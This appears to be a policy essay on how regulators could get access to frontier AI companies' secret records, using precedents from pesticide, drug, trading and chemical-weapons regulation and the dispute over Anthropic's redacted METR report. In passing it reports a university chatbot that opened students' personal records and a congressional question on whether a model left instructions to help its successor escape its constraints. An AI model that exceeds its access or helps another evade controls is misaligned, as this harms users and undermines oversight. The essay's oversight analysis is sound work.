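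Other regulators have handled valuable secrets. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews industries including pesticides, new chemicals and biological agents, and recommends sharing critical information about internal AI systems with cleared staff and selected government agencies.

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the complete formula. The public label names the active ingredients and usually gives only a total for the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise receives a new drug's full composition and manufacturing method. If a supplier doesn't want its customer to learn how it makes an ingredient, it can send the details directly to the FDA in a "drug master file", which the drug company cites in its application without seeing it. An AI regulator could similarly let a contractor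 that runs experiments for a frontier developer submit its own secrets directly.

Patents make disclosure easier for drug companies, because a rival that obtains the formula of a patented drug still can't legally sell it. AI developers rely far more on secrecy. Drug and pesticide companies also have a strong reason to cooperate, because they must hand over their formulas to get permission to sell, whereas an AI developer under inspection has no product approval to gain. However, an AI technique may lose most of its value within months, while a pesticide formula can stay valuable for decades.

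Trading firms fought off a similar demand. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed Regulation AT to reduce the risks of automated trading. The rule would have required firms to keep their trading programs' source code and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department under ordinary record-keeping rules, without a subpoena. The firms objected that the code was their most valuable property and that a subpoena would let them challenge a demand in court. They also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe.

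In November 2016, the CFTC revised the plan so that staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners themselves had to approve. That didn't satisfy opponents, including Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, who became the agency's chairman the next year. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles for exchanges, with no special procedure for obtaining source code.

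The episode shows the risk of starting with access to the most sensitive records. The original proposal treated source code as a routine record, and the later safeguards came after opposition had hardened. This doesn't prove that access to code is unworkable, since the agency's leadership had changed and the CFTC can still subpoena code in an investigation.

Chemical weapons inspections are the closest parallel to the on-site sample. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member country request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected country can use "managed access" to protect unrelated secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present. It may also have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every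 reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Under the same duty, an AI company that covered half a log would have to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

Managed access is well tested on paper and in exercises, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, though inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites. Their instruments can show that a nerve agent is absent without revealing what else is in the sample, and inspectors of AI research have nothing similar. The equivalent would be an AI system that reads every log and reports only whether a session broke the rule. Gioino reports that Chan called the AI tools investigators used on agents' records after the July 2026 incident "super, super unreliable", so for now a person has to do at least some of the reading.

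### What has leaked from regulators

Regulators have lost confidential information in several ways.

| Year | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | EPA | Released the formula of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup by mistake after a records request |
| 2011 | CFTC | A senator's office gave the press confidential data on oil traders' positions |
| 2011 | FDA | A chemist admitted trading shares using advance knowledge of drug decisions |
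| 2016 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Hackers read companies' unpublished results and traded on them |
| 2018 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Dutch authorities stopped Russian officers who were trying to hack its network from a parked car |
| 2023–25 | OCC | Hackers read bank supervisors' emails for well over a year |
| 2024 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Hackers entered a system holding chemical plants' security information; the agency found no evidence that they took any |

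The Roundup formula was the only secret in this list that was a recipe for a product. The FDA chemist, Cheng Yi Liang, made about $3.7 million by trading on whether the agency was about to approve a drug, and he didn't need to know how the drug was made. The release date of a developer's next model could be just as tempting to an AI regulator's staff, and a standing report might reveal it. Inspectors should therefore be banned from trading AI companies' shares, even if they never open a log.

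Four of the seven cases involve hackers who broke into an agency's systems or tried to. The OCC case is awkward for Chan, Winter and colleagues because they offer the agency as a model. The hackers got more than 150,000 emails, some of them about the condition of banks, and a few large banks then cut back on sending the agency information electronically. These cases strongly support having inspectors read logs at the company and take away only their verdict. The regulator would still keep the standing reports on its own computers, so it should delete figures it no longer needs.

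The list of failures probably understates the problem, because an inspector who remembers one useful number and repeats it at her next job may not leave the traces that a theft of files can. The list also doesn't show how rare failures are, since agencies have received confidential formulas for decades and have no reason to announce every file that stayed secret.

### A secret shared with the state first

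In the newest example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

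The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The public thus got a second opinion from another country's agency without seeing the method. An AI regulator could similarly have a reader from outside the original team confirm a finding before announcing it.

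Bitcoin's price still fell sharply once some of the information became public, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A short announcement can move markets even if it includes no technical details, so a regulator would have to plan the wording and timing of its public findings as carefully as it plans access to the logs.

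The companies had good reasons to cooperate here. They chose what to disclose, the finding demonstrated their models' abilities, and the government could help protect systems that the companies use too. The disclosure shows that two rivals will trust the government with a very dangerous secret, but they might be much less willing to show an inspector the log of an experiment that broke the law, because it would be evidence against them.

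## Whether secrecy justifies weaker detection

The day before that announcement, Anthropic refused to give a British House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's November report on how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. The letters between Anthropic and the committee contain much of the argument over whether fear of leaks should limit what inspectors see.

### The case for each position

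The companies' case rests on the fact that nobody can take back a leaked secret. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the committee that the redactions removed information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. A court might order a thief to pay damages, but a rival's engineers would still know that 13% mathematics works best. If the secret reached every developer, they would all move faster, and governments would have less time to prepare. White was defending the redactions in one report, but the same reasoning would support giving inspectors only coarse records and accepting that they will miss some violations.

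Security analysts give this view some support. The experts RAND consulted ranked people, including recruited insiders and careless talkers, as the main way know-how leaks, and every inspector is one more person who could talk. But know-how also leaks without inspectors, so only the extra risk they bring counts against inspection. For example, Anthropic blamed "human error" when it exposed its coding agent's source code in March 2026, according to *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026).

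Advocates of disclosure object to letting a company decide which evidence against it is secret. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, replied that the committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks". He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. A company that has broken a rule has a reason to call the proof confidential, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the evidence.

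In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, describes examining a university's chatbot that was meant to answer general questions. She found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it. August concludes that what outsiders learn about such failures usually depends on the developer's goodwill. She wants independent audits of testing environments as well as released products, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents. The companies can reply that they know best what a rival could use, and that an official might release something valuable by mistake, as happened with the Roundup formula.

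A third position is that access should depend on the rule and the strength of the suspicion. The EU AI Act partly reflects this position because it limits officials to requesting what they strictly need, as does Cankaya's proposal for steps of increasing disclosure. Byrne moved towards it in his reply, when he recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. However, a careful violator may never arouse suspicion, so inspectors would still need to read a few random samples.

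### A break-even test

A simple comparison helps to show where these positions differ. Closer access is worth its risk when:

gain in detection × harm of an undetected breach > added chance of a leak × loss from the leak

Suppose that reading detailed records makes an inspector 20 percentage points more likely to catch a breach, but adds 2 points to the chance of a leak. Access is then worthwhile if an undetected breach would do more than a tenth (2/20) as much harm as a leak. A regulator would have to estimate the real numbers.

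That calculation assumes a breach has taken place. An inspector could leak a file from any company but can catch a breach only where one has occurred, so the gain must be multiplied by the chance of a breach. If 5% of companies are in breach, the 20-point gain falls to 1 point per inspection, and a breach would have to do twice the leak's harm to offset the risk of a leak.

The table varies the inputs. The chances of a breach after one or two alarms come from the earlier example of 1,000 inspections.

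| Situation | Chance of a breach | Gain if there is one | Added leak risk | Access pays if a breach does more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach certain | 100% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.1 times the leak's harm |
| After two alarms | 77% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.13 times |
| After one alarm | 30% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.33 times |
| After one alarm, unskilled reader | 30% | 4 points | 2 points | 1.7 times |
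| Routine inspection | 5% | 20 points | 2 points | 2 times |
| Routine inspection, read on site | 5% | 20 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 times |

These results favour giving inspectors more access when there is more reason for suspicion. Without an alarm, a breach would have to do twice as much harm as a leak to justify an inspection, but after a single alarm it would have to do only a third as much. The results also suggest that the way an inspector reads the files can matter as much as the decision to let her read them. If keeping the files at the company cuts the leak risk tenfold, even a routine inspection can be worthwhile. Timing matters too, because an inspector who finds a breach after half the harm is done can prevent at most the other half.

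People disagree most about the harm of an undetected breach. Suppose a leak would do $2 billion of harm and a breach is certain. Access is then worthwhile if the breach would do more than $200 million of harm. Someone who imagines the breach as a missing signature on a harmless experiment will put the harm near zero. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI reached full self-improvement as soon as current trends suggest, it would probably kill everyone, while Bak-Coleman dismisses such fears. Reasonable estimates of the leak risk might differ tenfold, but these two views of the harm are so far apart that they would decide whether access is worthwhile under almost any leak risk.

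Anthropic and Byrne disagree less. White called METR's findings serious and said Anthropic broadly agreed with them, so the two sides mainly disagree about the risk of a leak from the committee. Byrne offered confidentiality to make a leak less likely. White's letter, written before that offer, didn't include an estimate of how likely one was.

Regulators may also count the loss to the public as a whole instead of the loss to the owner. If a leak costs Anthropic $2 billion but other companies and their customers gain $1.5 billion, the public loses $0.5 billion. If a breach is certain, the required harm then falls from $200 million to $50 million. If the leak went to a hostile state, the public could lose far more than the owner, which would raise the required harm.

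### When a leak speeds up dangerous research

A company can argue that people who fear automated AI research should fear leaks for the same reason. A stolen training recipe could save several developers a month or two each, based on the earlier estimates of how many months a secret is worth. Publishing a better agent scaffold might let many more people automate research.

But that fear is a reason to count both a leak and an undetected breach as more harmful. Suppose a leak puts four rivals two months ahead, or eight developer-months in total, while an undetected breach puts one developer six months ahead. If harm is proportional to those months, the breach does 0.75 times the harm of the leak. According to the table, closer access is then worth the leak risk after one alarm, and also in a routine inspection if the inspector reads on site. It isn't worth it in a routine inspection with the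 higher leak risk. Fear of speeding up research is therefore a good reason to control copies, but a poor reason to keep inspectors out when records already look suspicious.

The months may not be equally dangerous. Six months of unsupervised research could be worse than eight months shared among companies that supervise their research. But the leak could be worse than the breach if it also reached a developer with poor safeguards.

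### When a weak check reassures people

A weak inspection can do harm if officials trust it too much. In the earlier example of 1,000 inspections, only about 1% of the companies that passed were in breach. If the test caught 30% of violators instead of 80%, 35 violators would pass along with 855 innocent companies. About 3.9% of the companies that passed would be in breach, not much lower than the 5% before any inspection. Since a pass would look the same under either test, a regulator should publish its estimated detection rate next to the result.

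A company's own reports can also understate how much its AI development is accelerating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." A legislator who read only the public report in August might reasonably have decided that the matter could wait.

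That doesn't show that Anthropic used secrecy to hide an embarrassment, since METR's criticism appeared just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, a company with the right to redact could use it to hide one. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne's first letter asked for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. White gave one reason for all the redactions. It could be true of most and false of a few, and the committee would have no way to tell.

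### When a lighter rule reaches more companies

Less intrusive inspections may attract developers that would refuse stricter ones. Suppose all five developers would join a light scheme that catches 60% of breaches, while a strict scheme catches 80%. If all five were in breach, the light scheme would catch three on average. The strict scheme would catch 3.2 if one developer stayed out, but only 2.4 if two did. The developers that stay out may also be those with the most to hide, so counting members can make the light scheme look better than it is.

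This argument applies best to voluntary schemes and treaties, which companies and states can refuse to join. A company can't opt out of a national law so easily, though it might move some research abroad. Even light voluntary schemes don't guarantee participation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

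Legislators could instead protect secrets by choosing a rule that needs less evidence to enforce, but such a rule may also forbid less. Suppose that research without human direction would do 100 units of harm, and that a rule requiring signatures for large runs covers only 30 of them. Inspectors with coarse records might catch 90% of missing signatures and prevent 27 units of harm. A rule requiring human direction would prevent 50 units even if inspectors caught only half the violations, so it would prevent more harm despite its lower detection rate.

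The narrower rule could easily prevent more harm, for example if it covered 60 units and prevented 54. A rule on human direction also leaves more room for wrongful accusations, since inspectors have to judge what counts as direction. Legislators should therefore compare how much harm each rule would prevent, as well as how easily inspectors could check compliance.

### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

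After METR published its November report, the journalist Kelsey Piper called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should ask for the full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

The main argument for a subpoena is that it requires neither a new law nor the company's permission. Congress has to decide whether to regulate automated AI research, and a committee could read the redacted evidence in private. No federal rule limits the acceleration METR measured, so the committee would not be looking for a breach, but the break-even test still works if "harm of acting too late" replaces "harm of an undetected breach".

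The US government already demands evidence from AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation concerns safety incidents, so its demands may not cover METR's evidence on research speed.

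Requests without legal force have been less effective. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes House Democrats' attempt to get AI executives to testify under oath, which they couldn't do without the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. In one written question, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. A training recipe wouldn't show this, but the relevant agent logs might, so even a narrow question about safety can lead an inspector to detailed records.

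The best objection to a subpoena is that it would punish Anthropic for cooperating. Anthropic let METR in, and a rival that had refused would have no comparable report for Congress to demand. Other companies might decide never to invite an evaluator. Congress could reduce this problem by asking every frontier developer for the same kinds of records, whether or not an evaluator had visited, so that companies would gain nothing by keeping METR out.

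Leaks are another concern, since a senator's office once gave the press confidential data on oil traders. Congress could limit the damage from a leak by first demanding only METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its overall estimate of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, without metrics from individual training runs. It would also need a technical adviser, because researchers at METR and Anthropic had trouble interpreting the same evidence. If members could not understand the evidence, a subpoena would increase the risk of a leak without helping them decide anything.

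### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics distrust the companies' motives for asking for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that an industry has steered to its own advantage.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) raise a similar suspicion from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, they suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be Anthropic and OpenAI's rapid spending rather than safety. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

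The general worry about capture is plausible. If complying with inspections costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10% for one that takes in $200 million. A waiting period could also help the market leader by slowing its competitors. Detailed inspections would probably worsen the imbalance, because a small company has fewer people to answer an inspector's questions.

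Supporters of the plan reply that a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. A law can exempt small developers from its strictest requirements, as California's SB 53 does. A wait before using a new model for research would first delay whichever company has the strongest new model, which may be Anthropic. Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, who don't sell AI models, have asked for a much longer wait than Amodei has.

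Anthropic's secrecy makes the charge harder to answer. The company wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and White cited the industry's accelerating progress as the reason Amodei called for a slower pace. But Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence that could persuade a sceptic. A neutral expert allowed to examine that evidence could tell Congress whether the danger looked real without revealing to rivals how Anthropic trains its models. White acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

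### How to test a claim of secrecy

A regulator could start by requiring a separate reason for each redaction. Rather than just calling the information "commercially sensitive", the company would state what kind of information it had removed, who could use it and what they could do with it. That explanation might itself reveal something, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions, so the company could give the full explanation to a reviewer and a shorter one to the public.

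Every redaction should also have an expiry date, because most of these secrets lose value quickly. Open models took roughly five to nine months to match recent major advances, so nine months might be a sensible default for a training recipe. The company could ask for an extension if it gave a new reason. Expiry would not help an inspector who needs the information now, but it would let outsiders check old claims and see whether the company had been honest. Here is how the hypothetical developer's redactions might fare:

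| Removed passage | Company's reason | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13% mathematics works best | A rival could skip the trial runs | Accept for nine months |
| List of failed experiments | A rival could avoid repeating them | Accept for two years, then review |
| Release date of the next model | Rivals and share traders could act on it | Accept until the release |
| Research is 1.97 times as fast as before | A rival might decide to use more agents | Reject, since it reveals no method |
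| Managers approved 60 runs in two minutes | It would damage customers' confidence | Reject, since embarrassment is not a trade secret |

Someone with no stake in the result should make these decisions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's redactions before, but it depends on the company for future access. A regulator or judge could instead appoint a technical reviewer whom no developer employs or pays, and who faces the same limits on later jobs as an inspector.

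The reviewer must also be able to examine what a company left out of the unredacted document. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence from its February risk report. A company that knows a reviewer will check only its redactions could avoid scrutiny by writing a vaguer document.

To check the reviewer's judgment, the regulator could give several engineers a mix of removed passages and similar ones that the company had agreed to publish, without saying which were which. The engineers would rate how much each passage would help a rival. If they rated the removed passages no higher than the published ones, the company would have to explain why it treated them differently. The regulator could also keep count of each company's rejected secrecy claims, and require companies with many rejections to get permission before redacting anything else.
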